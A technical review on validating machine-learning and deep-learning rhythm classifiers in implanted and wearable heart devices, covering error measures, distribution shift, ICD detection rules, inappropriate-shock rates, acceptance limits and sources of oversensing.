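# Validating deep-learning signal classifiers in implanted and wearable heart devices against noise and changed conditions

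## Heart devices, their signals and where neural networks enter

Pacemakers, defibrillators, smartwatches and other heart devices record a signal from the body and sort it into classes, such as regular or irregular rhythms, or rhythms that do or do not need a shock. For decades engineers wrote the sorting rules by hand. More recently they have also trained neural networks for parts of the job. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (weights), which a computer fits to recordings labelled by experts. Validating such a classifier means measuring how often it is right in the conditions where it will be used, including noise, unfamiliar hardware and patients unlike those in the training data.

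The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, and two lower ones, the ventricles, which do most of the pumping. Its normal rhythm is called sinus rhythm. Atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver and the ventricles beat irregularly, raises the risk of stroke. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. It can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart pumps no blood and the patient dies within minutes unless a shock ends it. A pause is a gap of several seconds between beats. Asystole is the absence of beats, and a shock does not help it.

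### What each device senses and does

A pacemaker usually sits under the skin below the collarbone, with one or more insulated wires (leads) running through a vein into the heart. Electrodes on the leads record the electrogram, the heart's electrical signal measured in or near the heart. If the pacemaker detects no beat within a programmed interval, it delivers a small pulse to trigger one.

An implantable defibrillator (ICD) has similar leads and treats dangerously fast rhythms. It can first treat ventricular tachycardia by pacing the heart slightly faster than the tachycardia, which often ends it without pain. If that fails, or if the ventricles are fibrillating, the ICD delivers a shock. In one type, the lead runs under the skin of the chest and does not enter the heart, so the signal looks more like an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording made from the skin or just under it.

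An implanted heart monitor records an ECG from under the skin of the chest but gives no therapy. It is about the size of a paperclip. It continuously overwrites its memory until a trigger makes it keep a stretch of signal, called an episode, which it later transmits to a server for the clinic. The triggers are simple. In one Abbott model, described in a clearance letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025), the physician sets the length of a pause, a slow and a fast heart rate, the number of fast intervals and the minimum duration of atrial fibrillation. The monitor can also skip storing episodes while the signal is noisy.

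The remaining devices stay outside the body. An automated external defibrillator (AED) analyses the heart rhythm through two pads that a bystander sticks to the chest, then advises or delivers a shock. A wearable defibrillator does the same for a patient at risk for some weeks or months, who wears it day and night as a vest or adhesive patches. An ECG patch only records, usually for one or two weeks. A smartwatch shines light into the wrist and measures how much returns, which varies with each pulse of blood. The resulting signal, the photoplethysmogram (PPG), traces the mechanical heartbeat and does not directly record the heart's electrical activity. Many watches can also record a short ECG when the wearer touches the case with the other hand.

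### From one heartbeat to a decision

When the ventricles activate during a heartbeat in a patient with an ICD, the voltage between two implanted electrodes swings by perhaps ten millivolts within a few hundredths of a second. The same beat measures about one millivolt on the skin, where muscles, mains wiring and shifting electrodes can add voltages of similar size.

An amplifier enlarges the voltage swing. A filter then weakens signals that change too slowly to be a heartbeat, such as drift from breathing, or too quickly, such as muscle activity. A converter measures the voltage at fixed intervals, typically 100 to 500 times a second, turning the beat into a list of numbers. Filters and sampling rates differ between makers, so devices from two makers in the same patient would turn the same beat into different numbers.

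The beat detector compares those numbers with a threshold. When the signal crosses it, the detector registers a beat, ignores its input for a short time to avoid counting the same beat twice, and then gradually lowers the threshold until the next crossing. The heart rate in beats per minute is 60,000 divided by the interval between beats in milliseconds, so beats 300 milliseconds apart mean a rate of 200. Oversensing happens at this step, when the detector also counts a burst of noise or the smaller wave that the heart produces as it recovers from each beat. The intervals then shrink, the apparent rate can double, and every later rule that uses the intervals works from wrong values.

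An ICD then applies a short series of rules. *Implementation of Machine Learning to Improve Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Detection Algorithms* (Newell, Callaway and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set. The rate must exceed a limit. The device then checks the onset (a sudden jump points to tachycardia, a gradual climb to exercise), the stability of the intervals, and the morphology, meaning whether the beats still have the shape of the patient's normal ones. The paper's data support checking stability. Two specialists judged whether ICD therapy had been appropriate in each of 54 events. The standard deviation of the 16 intervals before therapy averaged about 12 milliseconds in the appropriate cases and 67 in the inappropriate ones, as would be expected if irregular atrial fibrillation had triggered the inappropriate therapy.

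A neural network can classify a heart signal without a beat detector. Its input might be ten seconds of signal, which at 250 samples a second is 2,500 numbers. Successive layers combine neighbouring numbers into larger patterns, and the last layer produces a score for each class. The classifier reports atrial fibrillation if the score for that class exceeds the operating threshold, say 0.7. The network has no built-in rule that irregular intervals matter. Training favours whatever patterns separated the labels in the training set. These may include the shape of a beat, how noise differs from a beat, or even the hum of one maker's amplifier if most of the fibrillation recordings came from that maker.

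A tester can often work out on paper which rhythms a stability rule will misclassify, but usually has to find a network's failures by experiment. The two approaches overlap, though. Many learned classifiers take hand-designed measurements, such as interval variability, as input and learn from data only how to combine them.

### Four places for a network

Neural networks in implant care most often run on a server that receives episodes, to reduce the workload of reviewing them. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification of Atrial High-Rate Episodes* (2026) reports that more than 650,000 people in Europe receive a pacemaker or ICD each year, and that 73 to 90% of remote transmissions call for no action. By its account, deep learning (networks with many layers) is used mainly to remove false alerts from implanted heart monitors, and has had limited use for other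 implanted heart devices. Such a filter receives only the episodes that the implant's own rules have stored, so it can discard false alarms but cannot recover an arrhythmia that the implant missed. A reported sensitivity of 99% therefore means that the filter recognized 99% of the true episodes that reached it.

An ECG patch worn for two weeks records more than a million heartbeats, too many to read one by one. A neural network labels the whole recording, and a technician and a physician check a selection before anyone acts on it. No trigger selects segments for the network, so it must also label signal recorded during sleep, showers and exercise, most of which a monitor's trigger would skip.

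On a smartwatch, the classifier's output goes to the wearer without a professional reviewing the signal first. The watch takes readings in the background and, if it finds an irregular pulse, displays a notification suggesting that the wearer see a doctor. Most wearers have no heart disease.

In the remaining role, the classifier's output determines therapy. There is no time to review it, and errors are much more serious than in the other roles because they can lead to an unnecessary shock or a death.

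### What is on the market in 2026

Neural-network filters for implanted heart monitors are the best-documented case. Abbott's *Changing the Game* (2026) describes neural networks in the cloud that re-classify atrial fibrillation and pause episodes from its Assert-IQ monitor before the clinic receives them. Abbott trained them on thousands of specialist-labelled recordings from more than 1,000 clinics and locked the models when it applied to FDA, so that the same input always gives the same output. By the company's own figures, the networks removed 81% of the false positives for atrial fibrillation and 91% for pauses on a separate set of labelled recordings. Abbott says they did this while "maintaining high episode sensitivity" but gives no sensitivity figure for that set. It also reports a prospective study of 151 patients, with an external recorder as the reference, in which the networks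 kept every true detection of atrial fibrillation.

Other makers sell comparable products. Medtronic has a server-based filter called AccuRhythm, and in May 2024 it extended AI filtering to its older Reveal LINQ monitor, according to its *Cardiac Rhythm Management* news page. BIOTRONIK (2023) announced FDA approval of a monitor with an "AI-powered" algorithm against false detections. Independent software has followed. Implicity (2026) announced in July that FDA had cleared its filter for monitors from Abbott, Biotronik, Boston Scientific and Medtronic. The filter screens the alerts that remain after the maker's own filter, and the company claims up to 76% fewer false positives. US sales were then still some months away. Validating the product is awkward because its input depends on four other companies' devices and filters, any of which can change.

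Software for analyzing long patch recordings and irregular-rhythm notifications on watches are both established products. iRhythm, which sells the Zio patch, describes its FDA-cleared analysis as deep-learned. Apple has offered a cleared irregular-rhythm notification since 2018, but the first version worked from the variation in the intervals between pulses, so clearance alone does not establish that a product uses a neural network. The clearance letter may not settle this either. FDA (2026) renewed the clearance of Biotronik's monitor in May with a letter that lists the five arrhythmias it detects and does not mention AI.

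In pacemakers and ICDs, hand-designed rules probably still control treatment, and neural networks work only on transmitted data. In 2024, Newell and colleagues described ICD detection as based on rate, onset, stability and morphology. Their proposed replacement is far from ready for use in a device. They digitised printouts, copied the intervals by hand, and fitted two simple statistical classifiers to 42 appropriate and 12 inappropriate therapies. Their best reported error rate is about 2.4%, but they measured it without a separate set of test patients and picked the most favourable time window afterwards. Even in that window, the classifier would have withheld therapy in two of the 42 cases that needed it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a 2025 review, lists implants that adjust their own programming among the approaches researchers are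 still exploring. No pacemaker or ICD approved in 2025 or 2026 appears to use a learned model to decide on therapy, but this is hard to confirm because manufacturers do not publish their full detection code.

A learned classifier that controls therapy has already passed US review in a wearable device. On 30 April 2025 FDA approved Element Science's Jewel, a defibrillator worn as adhesive patches. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) states that a machine-learning model decides whether each segment of ECG, several seconds long, is shockable. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and not a neural network. When a fixed number of consecutive segments are classified as shockable, an alarm starts. After further analysis, the device waits another eight seconds, during which a conscious patient can hold off the shock, and then delivers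 150 joules. FDA notes that the Jewel had not yet been marketed in any country, although Fierce Biotech's *Element Science's wearable defibrillator patch wins FDA approval* reports earlier approvals in the UK and Europe.

Healio's *FDA clears AI algorithm for detection of worsening HF* (2024) describes a machine-learning model that uses data from implanted devices to alert the care team when a patient's risk of worsening heart failure passes a set level. This product is near the boundary of the subject because it forecasts illness rather than classifying a rhythm, and most of the tests for noise and rhythm errors would need a different design.

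### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

FDA's summary of the Jewel also includes counts that illustrate the basic measures. Element Science tested the model on recordings it had collected independently of the training data, one per person. Some came from the Jewel and others from similar AEDs with electrodes in the same orientation. The following table shows the numbers of recordings, calculated from the published percentages. It covers rhythms that clearly do or do not need a shock, and leaves out 159 recordings of intermediate rhythms, for which the guideline sets no target.

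| Model's answer | Shock needed | No shock needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shockable | 255 | 3 |
| Not shockable | 1 | 283 |
| Total | 256 | 286 |

(FDA prints a total of 306 for the non-shockable rhythms, but its own rows add up to 286, and so does the overall total of 701 once one subtracts the other groups.)

Sensitivity is the share of true events that the classifier detects, here 255 of 256 (99.6%). Specificity is the share of non-events that it rejects, here 283 of 286 (99.0%). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, here 255 of 258 (98.8%).

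The first two describe how the classifier treats each class. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is, and in this test almost half of the recordings needed a shock, which is nothing like ordinary life. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and a share p of true events,

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

If one segment in a thousand were shockable, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 9%, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

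That figure is not a forecast for the Jewel, for two reasons that matter in any validation. First, specificity also depends on the mix of cases. All three errors occurred among the 100 recordings of asystole, and none among the 135 of sinus rhythm, which is the wearer's rhythm nearly all of the time. No errors in 135 recordings is still modest evidence, and the lower confidence limit that FDA gives for sinus rhythm is 98.0%. Second, the device requires several shockable segments in a row. This removes isolated errors very effectively, but it helps much less against an artefact that lasts half a minute, because the errors then also come in a row.

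### Distribution shift

All these numbers hold for data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a model was trained and the data it meets in use. Write x for the signal and y for its correct label. The training data follow some joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each signal occurs together with each label, and a shift is any change in it. The joint distribution splits in two ways,

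P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y),

and the usual kinds of shift correspond to changes in one of the factors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a team trains a network on recordings from patients at rest, and the patients then use the device at home. Fast sinus rhythm from climbing stairs was rare in the training data and is now common. A cardiologist would label each strip as before, but the network was trained on few strips like these.

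In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change, but the signals within each class look the same as before. For example, a filter for atrial fibrillation might be trained on episodes of which half were genuine, and then used in patients who received a monitor because of fainting, among whom one episode in twenty is genuine. Its sensitivity and specificity can stay the same while its positive predictive value falls sharply.

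The relation P(y | x) between signal and label can also change, which many authors call concept shift. A four-second flat line most likely means that the heart paused if the monitor sits firmly in the tissue, but more often means lost contact if the monitor has come loose in its pocket under the skin. A new definition changes the relation too. If a clinic raises the minimum duration for an episode of atrial fibrillation from 30 seconds to two minutes, a one-minute episode no longer gets that label.

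Real changes seldom fit these categories neatly. *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts shifts in ECG data by their cause. A new patient population changes P(x). A new sensor changes P(x | y) because it records the same rhythm differently, and by Bayes' rule this usually changes both P(x) and P(y | x). Medical practice and the health of a population change over the years, while recording conditions such as exercise or surgery alter the signal from hour to hour. The paper also counts a change in the type of signal as a shift, as when a model pre-trained on ECGs is applied to the PPG. Several causes often act at once, as in the paper's example of a model built on young adults and then used on elderly patients who wear a different device.

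The formal kinds of change are still worth distinguishing because they are detected differently. A new sensor or population generally alters the signals, which a maker can monitor without knowing any correct answers. A pure change in P(y | x) leaves the incoming signals unchanged, so the maker can discover that the classifier's answers have become wrong only by obtaining new labels, either from an expert or from a second recording made at the same time.

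## Stating the decision and the cost of each error

"Detects atrial fibrillation" is too vague a claim to test. Before collecting any test data, a team has to write down what goes into the classifier, the exact question it answers, who or what acts on the answer and how soon, and what happens after a false positive or a false negative.

Medtronic's server-side filters show why the question a classifier answers must be stated exactly. According to *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions*, an episode counts as atrial fibrillation only if it lasts at least two minutes, and as a pause only if it lasts at least three seconds. The filter must therefore decide whether a stored episode contains at least two minutes of atrial fibrillation. It should reject a 90-second run, even though the patient does have atrial fibrillation. If the experts who label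 the test set apply a 30-second rule, this correct rejection will be counted as a miss.

### What follows a wrong answer

The same network could serve in any of the roles below, but the errors would have very different consequences.

| | Server filter | Watch notification | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | An episode that the monitor has stored | Pulse readings taken in the background | The electrogram, without interruption |
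| Who acts on the answer | Clinic staff | The wearer | The device |
| Time available | Hours to days | Days | Seconds |
| After a false alarm | Staff review a worthless episode | Worry, a visit to a doctor, tests | A painful shock |
| After a miss | The clinic does not see the episode | The wearer gets no prompt | Death within minutes, if the ventricles are fibrillating |

When a filter discards a true episode, the mistake is hard to notice because nobody at the clinic normally looks at what was discarded. The Medtronic filters removed 88.2% of false tachycardia detections and 97.4% of false pauses in validation, while losing less than 1% of the true ones. The harm from those losses depends on the patient. Someone who has 50 episodes of atrial fibrillation and loses one will probably be diagnosed from another, unless their ECG has an unusual shape that makes the filter discard every episode.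 But someone who faints once a year may have only one pause on record, and losing it can delay a pacemaker. The team should therefore count missed patients as well as missed episodes.

False alarms take clinic staff time to read, and enough of them will eventually cause someone to miss a true one. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that nearly nine in ten arrhythmia alarms in intensive care are false, and that staff become desensitized and respond late.

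A false notification from a watch sends a healthy person for an ECG and perhaps two weeks of wearing a patch monitor. If the watch misses an arrhythmia, the wearer is roughly as well off as they would have been without it, unless they took the lack of a notification as reassurance and ignored symptoms. This is a reason to set the operating threshold high and to state plainly that a wearer can have an arrhythmia without getting a notification.

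*Cardiac arrhythmia spot light* describes failure to sense ventricular fibrillation as the most common cause of death among ICD patients in a three-year, countywide post-mortem study of sudden deaths. It also reports that one maker's device failed to sense ventricular fibrillation that another maker's device detected on the same lead and at similar sensitivity settings.

An inappropriate shock is usually survivable, but it can start a dangerous arrhythmia. *Management of patients with an electrical storm or clustered ventricular arrhythmias*, a European consensus statement, reproduces a recording in which an ICD classified noise from a damaged lead as ventricular fibrillation and delivered a shock that started real fibrillation. How often such shocks shorten life is less clear. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* reports that patients in a large trial,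 MADIT II, who received an inappropriate shock had twice the risk of death. But many of these shocks follow atrial fibrillation, which is itself a sign of a sicker heart, and the review cites a comparison in which shocks from lead failure were not associated with a worse prognosis. The underlying illness therefore probably explains part of the link.

### How an ICD arrives at a shock

A learned detector would have to replace, or fit into, a sequence of rules that already reflects these costs. Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, give the maker's own account of one such sequence:

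1. The physician divides heart rates into zones. With two zones, the default limits are 160 and 200 beats per minute. The device marks every new interval between beats as fast or slow for each zone.
2. An episode begins when 8 of the last 10 intervals are fast, and the count stays valid while at least 6 of 10 are. This slack is useful because the signal in ventricular fibrillation is small and uneven, so the detector misses some beats.
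3. A duration timer starts. If the count drops below 6, the timer returns to zero. When it runs out, the latest interval must also be in the zone.
4. The onset, stability and morphology checks, called discriminators, can now hold back therapy if the physician has switched them on. For morphology, the device compares the beats with a stored template. With a lead in the atrium, the device can also compare the two rates, and ventricles that beat faster than the atria lead to therapy whatever the other checks find.
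5. Before a shock, the device can check that the arrhythmia is still present. The physician can instead commit it to deliver the shock.

After a shock, the device decides whether the arrhythmia has ended or needs treating again. This step, called redetection, often requires fewer fast intervals than the initial detection. A St Jude Medical device described in *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* needed 12 fast intervals to declare ventricular fibrillation the first time and 6 after a shock.

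Several of the Boston Scientific rules favour therapy when the rhythm is uncertain. If the device has no stored template, it classifies the beats as abnormal. An optional timer overrides the discriminators when a fast rhythm lasts too long. Raising the template-match threshold, which is 94% by default, makes the device treat more true ventricular tachycardia but also more harmless fast rhythms. *A trial design for evaluation of empiric programming of implantable cardioverter defibrillators* describes a similar trade-off in Medtronic devices. A retrospective analysis found that moving one boundary might remove 32% of inappropriate detections but misclassify or delay detection of 0.8% of dangerous rhythms.

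### How often ICDs shock inappropriately

The most informative trial, MADIT-RIT, changed only the device's settings. It randomized 1,500 patients with no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms to three ways of programming the device, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012). Therapy means painless pacing or a shock, and the percentages are shares of patients.

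| Programming (rate in beats per minute, delay before therapy) | Inappropriate therapy | Inappropriate shock | Appropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional: 170–199 after 2.5 s, 200 and above after 1 s | 20% | 4% | 22% | 6.6% |
| High-rate: 200 and above after 2.5 s | 4% | 2% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delayed: 170–199 after 60 s, 200–249 after 12 s, 250 and above after 2.5 s | 5% | 3% | 6% | 4.3% |

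Waiting longer before treating, or not treating slower tachycardias, reduced inappropriate therapy by about three quarters or more. Nearly all of the reduction was in pacing, and the differences in inappropriate shocks could be due to chance. Appropriate therapy fell too, which suggests that many ventricular tachycardias end on their own. Deaths were significantly lower only in the high-rate group, and the summary describes the results as hypothesis-generating. Boston Scientific funded the trial.

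Rates of inappropriate shock are now low for ICDs with leads inside the heart. In *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024) followed 2,998 patients who received a device at one Copenhagen hospital between 2010 and 2020. Over a median of 4.3 years, 82 of them (2.7%) had an inappropriate shock, a rate of 0.49 per 100 patient-years. The researchers estimated that about four years of treatment led to one inappropriate shock for every 36 patients implanted before new programming guidelines in 2015, and one for every 86 implanted afterwards. The treating staff entered the follow-up data, so the registry may have missed or mislabelled some shocks. In MADIT II, which began in 1997, 13% of the 719 ICD patients had an inappropriate shock within two years, according to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic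 Devices*.

Electrodes outside the heart have produced more errors. In the main trial of a recent type of ICD with its lead under the breastbone, reported in *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*, 9.8% of patients had an inappropriate shock within one year and 17.5% within three. About half of the episodes arose because the device counted the small wave from the atria as a beat. Medtronic added a rule against this, and a simulation on the trial's recordings predicted 29% fewer inappropriate shocks. Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, then found a one-year rate of 7.1% (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.4) among 706 registry patients who had the new rule. That is 28% lower than in the trial and close to the prediction,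 although the patients were different and the comparison was not randomized. The main cause was now signals from outside the heart, which accounted for 30 of the 74 episodes.

For ICDs with the lead under the skin of the chest, the same trial report gives one-year rates of inappropriate shocks of 13.1% in the approval trial, 6.7% in a study after approval, and 3.1% in a study that excluded patients who had already survived a dangerous arrhythmia. Children fare worse, with inappropriate shocks in 22% of those in *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year population study. These shocks were often triggered by a fast but normal heart rate during exercise, and they fell markedly once physicians used higher rate limits and longer detection times.

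Published rates of inappropriate shocks differ partly because they use different denominators. Newell and colleagues state that up to one in four ICD shocks may be inappropriate. In Copenhagen, 82 of the 426 patients who had any shock (19%) had an inappropriate one, which seems similar, but across all patients the rate was about one in 200 per year. The 19% indicates how far to trust a shock that has occurred. An acceptance limit needs the yearly rate, which measures how often patients receive a false shock.

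Missed arrhythmias are harder to count. *Sensing and detection performance of the novel, small-diameter OmniaSecure defibrillation lead* reports that ICDs detected all 670 spontaneous episodes that they treated appropriately in 94 patients, with no reports of under-detection. But that total includes only episodes the device treated, so a missed one would have been discovered only if the patient collapsed or another recorder was running.

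### What machine-learning studies have shown

Arguments for learned detection in ICDs usually start with the burden of programming. *TinyML Design Contest for Life-Threatening Ventricular Arrhythmia Detection* (2023), which describes a competition for networks small enough to run on an implant, cites hundreds of adjustable parameters and describes current methods as simple rules that nobody has updated for decades. The complaint about parameters is fair, but the one about outdated rules is overstated, since Medtronic added a rule to its newest device after the main trial.

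*Personalized Deep Learning for Ventricular Arrhythmias Detection on Medical IoT Systems* (Jia, Ping and Wang, 2020) goes further than most studies by adapting a network to each patient. The system combines a monitor inside the heart with one on the skin, and retrains the network on a server. The paper reports accuracy comparable to a traditional algorithm's, a 6.6% reduction in the inappropriate shock rate, and an average computing time of 71 milliseconds, which is more than fast enough. The reduction is hard to interpret because a traditional algorithm's performance depends so much on its settings. MADIT-RIT cut inappropriate therapy from 20% to 4% without a new algorithm, so a fair comparison needs an ICD programmed as physicians would program it today.

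Newell and colleagues' small study shows how an overall error rate can hide how serious the errors are. On the final ten intervals before therapy, their linear classifier made three mistakes in 54 events, all of them unnecessary treatments. Their quadratic classifier made two, both of them the withheld therapies already mentioned. On these counts, the quadratic classifier is preferable only if a missed arrhythmia is less than one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which cardiologists would not accept.

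The headline error of 2.4% makes the distortion worse. It matches the average of the two classes' error rates, 2 of 42 and 0 of 12. Because there were fewer inappropriate events, each unnecessary treatment weighs three and a half times as much in that average as each missed arrhythmia. (The paper does acknowledge that the quadratic classifier's errors are the more dangerous kind.)

Other researchers have used deep learning before the device is implanted. *Deep learning-based insights on T:R ratio behaviour during prolonged screening* (ElRefai, Abouelasaad and colleagues, 2022) studies how the size of the recovery wave relative to the main wave changes over time in candidates for a subcutaneous ICD. A large recovery wave makes oversensing more likely. A mistake at this stage leads to a poor choice of device, but a clinician has time to catch it.

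### A year of ten-second windows

Suppose a network classifies consecutive ten-second windows, making about 3.16 million decisions per patient each year. With a specificity of 99.99% per window, it misclassifies one in 10,000 harmless windows, or about 316 a year. If each of these errors led to a shock, the patient would receive nearly one a day. To match the Copenhagen rate of one inappropriate shock in about 200 patient-years, the network could make only one such error in roughly 640 million windows.

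No realistic test set could demonstrate that. ICDs avoid the problem in two ways. First, they apply their discriminators only after the heart rate passes a limit, which removes most of the decisions. A network could use the same limit, but the team would then have to measure its specificity on fast rhythms, where errors are more likely. Second, ICDs require the fast rhythm to persist. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* describes a current setting in which 30 of the last 40 intervals must be shorter than 300 milliseconds, which takes about nine seconds.

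As with the Jewel, a persistence rule helps much less when errors come in a row. To calculate the effect, let N be the number of windows in a year, q the chance that a harmless window gets a false detection, and r the chance that the window after a false one is false too. A share 1 − r of the Nq false windows begins a new run of errors, and a run reaches at least k windows with probability r^(k−1). The expected number of false detections per year is then

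N × q × (1 − r) × r^(k−1).

| Chance that an error repeats (r) | 1 window needed | 3 in a row | 6 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent errors) | 316 | 0.000003 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 158 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 26 | 19 |

If errors are independent, requiring a detection in three consecutive windows almost eliminates false detections. If an error has a 90% chance of repeating in the next window, the same requirement removes only about a fifth of them. A broken lead or an hour of atrial fibrillation produces these repeated errors. The St Jude case is an extreme example. A 40-year-old woman had a supraventricular tachycardia at 155 beats per minute, which her ICD classified correctly for 127 seconds. The rate then rose briefly into the fibrillation zone, and by the time the capacitor had charged, it had slowed only as far as a monitoring zone. The device did not count beats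 in that zone as normal rhythm, so it could neither cancel the shock nor close the episode, and it shocked her six times.

A persistence rule that requires three consecutive ten-second windows also delays a necessary shock by half a minute. If the network recognizes ventricular fibrillation in each window with 99% probability, independently of the other windows, it recognizes three in a row only 97% of the time. This is one reason to require most of the recent intervals to qualify, as ICDs do, rather than all of them. A validation report should therefore give false detections per patient-year, measured on long continuous recordings with the persistence rule switched on. The team cannot convert a per-window specificity into that figure unless it also measures r.

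### The same filter in two clinics

For a filter on a server, the number of true events matters more than the number of windows. If a filter with 99% sensitivity and 97% specificity receives 1,000 episodes from a clinic where 20% are genuine, it passes on 198 of the 200 true episodes and 24 of the 800 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 198/222, or about 89%. If only 2% are genuine, it passes on about 20 true episodes and 29 false ones, and its positive predictive value drops to about 40%.

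The published figures for Medtronic's filters need the same care. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis* gives positive predictive values of 90 to 95%. A filter that keeps 99% of true episodes and removes 88.2% of false ones reaches 90% only if about half of the incoming episodes are true. If one in ten were true, the positive predictive value would be about 48%. To estimate its future workload, a clinic first needs to count how many of its own episodes are true.

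### Turning costs into acceptance limits

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It requires the maker to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not provide numerical limits. For AEDs, a professional guideline gives targets for sensitivity and specificity. For each type of classifier error, the maker estimates how often it will put someone in a hazardous situation and how likely that situation is to cause harm. The maker then works backwards from a tolerable rate of harm to set a limit on how often the classifier can make that error.

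Frodi and colleagues found 2.34 first appropriate ICD shocks per 100 patient-years, which can serve as a rough rate of arrhythmias that need a shock. If the maker tolerates one missed arrhythmia per 10,000 patient-years, the classifier may miss at most 0.0001/0.0234 of them, or about 0.43%, so its sensitivity must be at least 99.57%. When a test on n independent events finds no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit for the miss rate is about 3/n, so the maker would need about 700 events without a miss. The OmniaSecure study had slightly fewer, with 670 episodes, and because these came from only 94 patients, they are equivalent to considerably fewer than 670 independent events.

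If the limit is one inappropriate shock per 200 patient-years and a typical patient has 20 fast but harmless episodes a year, the classifier can misclassify at most one such episode in 4,000, a specificity of 99.975% per episode. Demonstrating this in a test without errors would require 12,000 independent episodes. Both tolerances and the 20 episodes are illustrative assumptions. A manufacturer would have to justify its own values, including the share of missed episodes that would end in death, since some ventricular tachycardias stop without treatment.

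Under the standard, if the classifier cannot meet a limit, the maker should look first for a safer design, then for protective measures, and only then rely on warnings. For a server filter, a safer design might move doubtful episodes to the bottom of the list instead of deleting them. A protective measure might be a monthly review of a random sample of discarded episodes, which would also let the clinic estimate how many true episodes it is losing.

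The maker should fix these limits before it sees any results, and change them later only on evidence from whole populations. In ICD programming, patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never know it, whereas a failure to treat leaves a detailed record (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020, *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*). A maker that adjusts its threshold after each reported death will therefore drift towards more shocks, with no comparable reports to show when it has gone too far.

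## Listing the noise and the changes the device will meet

A limit of one inappropriate shock per 200 patient-years applies to every signal the device will record, so the team has to list those signals before collecting test data. For each one, the team needs to know what the waveform looks like, which rhythm it imitates or hides, and how often it occurs. Some signals come from events that last seconds, such as a cough, while changes such as a new lead design alter every later recording.

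The share of inappropriate shocks caused by noise and oversensing varies widely between devices. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* summarizes the ALTITUDE-NOISE analysis, in which noise and oversensing accounted for 8.5% of 1,570 inappropriate shocks. Boersma and colleagues followed patients whose lead ran under the breastbone, and found that noise and oversensing accounted for 54 of 74 inappropriately shocked episodes (73%). A team that copies its list from another device will therefore weight the entries wrongly.

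### Other waves of the heartbeat

On an ECG, a heartbeat normally produces a P wave from the atria, a tall R wave as the ventricles activate, and a T wave as the ventricles recover. The R wave and the small waves beside it form the QRS complex. A beat detector in the ventricle should count only the R wave.

If the device counts the T wave as well as the R wave, the intervals alternate between R to T and T to R, so a plot of them shows two parallel lines. Counting both waves doubles the measured rate, which during exercise can reach the range where the device detects ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation.

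How often T-wave oversensing happens depends strongly on the device's maker. In *T-Wave Oversensing with Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators*, Strik, Ploux and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24,379 episodes that ICDs had transmitted to three French hospitals. They found T-wave oversensing in 60 of 1,733 patients with Medtronic devices and in none of 674 with Boston Scientific devices.

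Part of the difference probably comes from the detection threshold. In both makes it starts at 75% of the height of the R wave, but Medtronic caps the starting value at eight times the programmed sensitivity, usually 2.4 millivolts (mV). After an R wave of 20 mV, the Boston Scientific threshold starts at 15 mV and the Medtronic one at 2.4 mV, low enough for a large T wave to cross. The cap doesn't change the threshold after R waves below 3.2 mV, so it cannot explain every case. Strik and colleagues suspect that the makers' unpublished filters also contribute. They could not check whether the less sensitive device misses more fibrillation.

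Only two of the 60 patients received inappropriate therapy. In most of the others, the oversensing stopped before the device had counted enough fast intervals. The morphology check prevented therapy in a further 19 episodes. It withholds therapy if three of the last eight beats match the patient's template, and during T-wave oversensing about four of the eight are real R waves. T-wave oversensing seems to cause more trouble in children. In *Outcomes for patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator at <19 years of age*, a Swedish national study, it caused 26% of 31 inappropriate shocks.

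P waves are usually too small for a device to count as heartbeats unless an electrode lies close to the atria or the atria are enlarged. They caused 23 of the 74 episodes in Boersma and colleagues' registry. *Inappropriate shock caused by P wave oversensing in an entirely subcutaneous ICD* (Mulder, Maass and Blaauw, 2018) describes a 28-year-old woman with enlarged atria whose device shocked her after a bicycle ride because it had counted both waves. A pacemaker that makes the same error mistakes the P wave for a ventricular beat and withholds a pulse that the patient needs.

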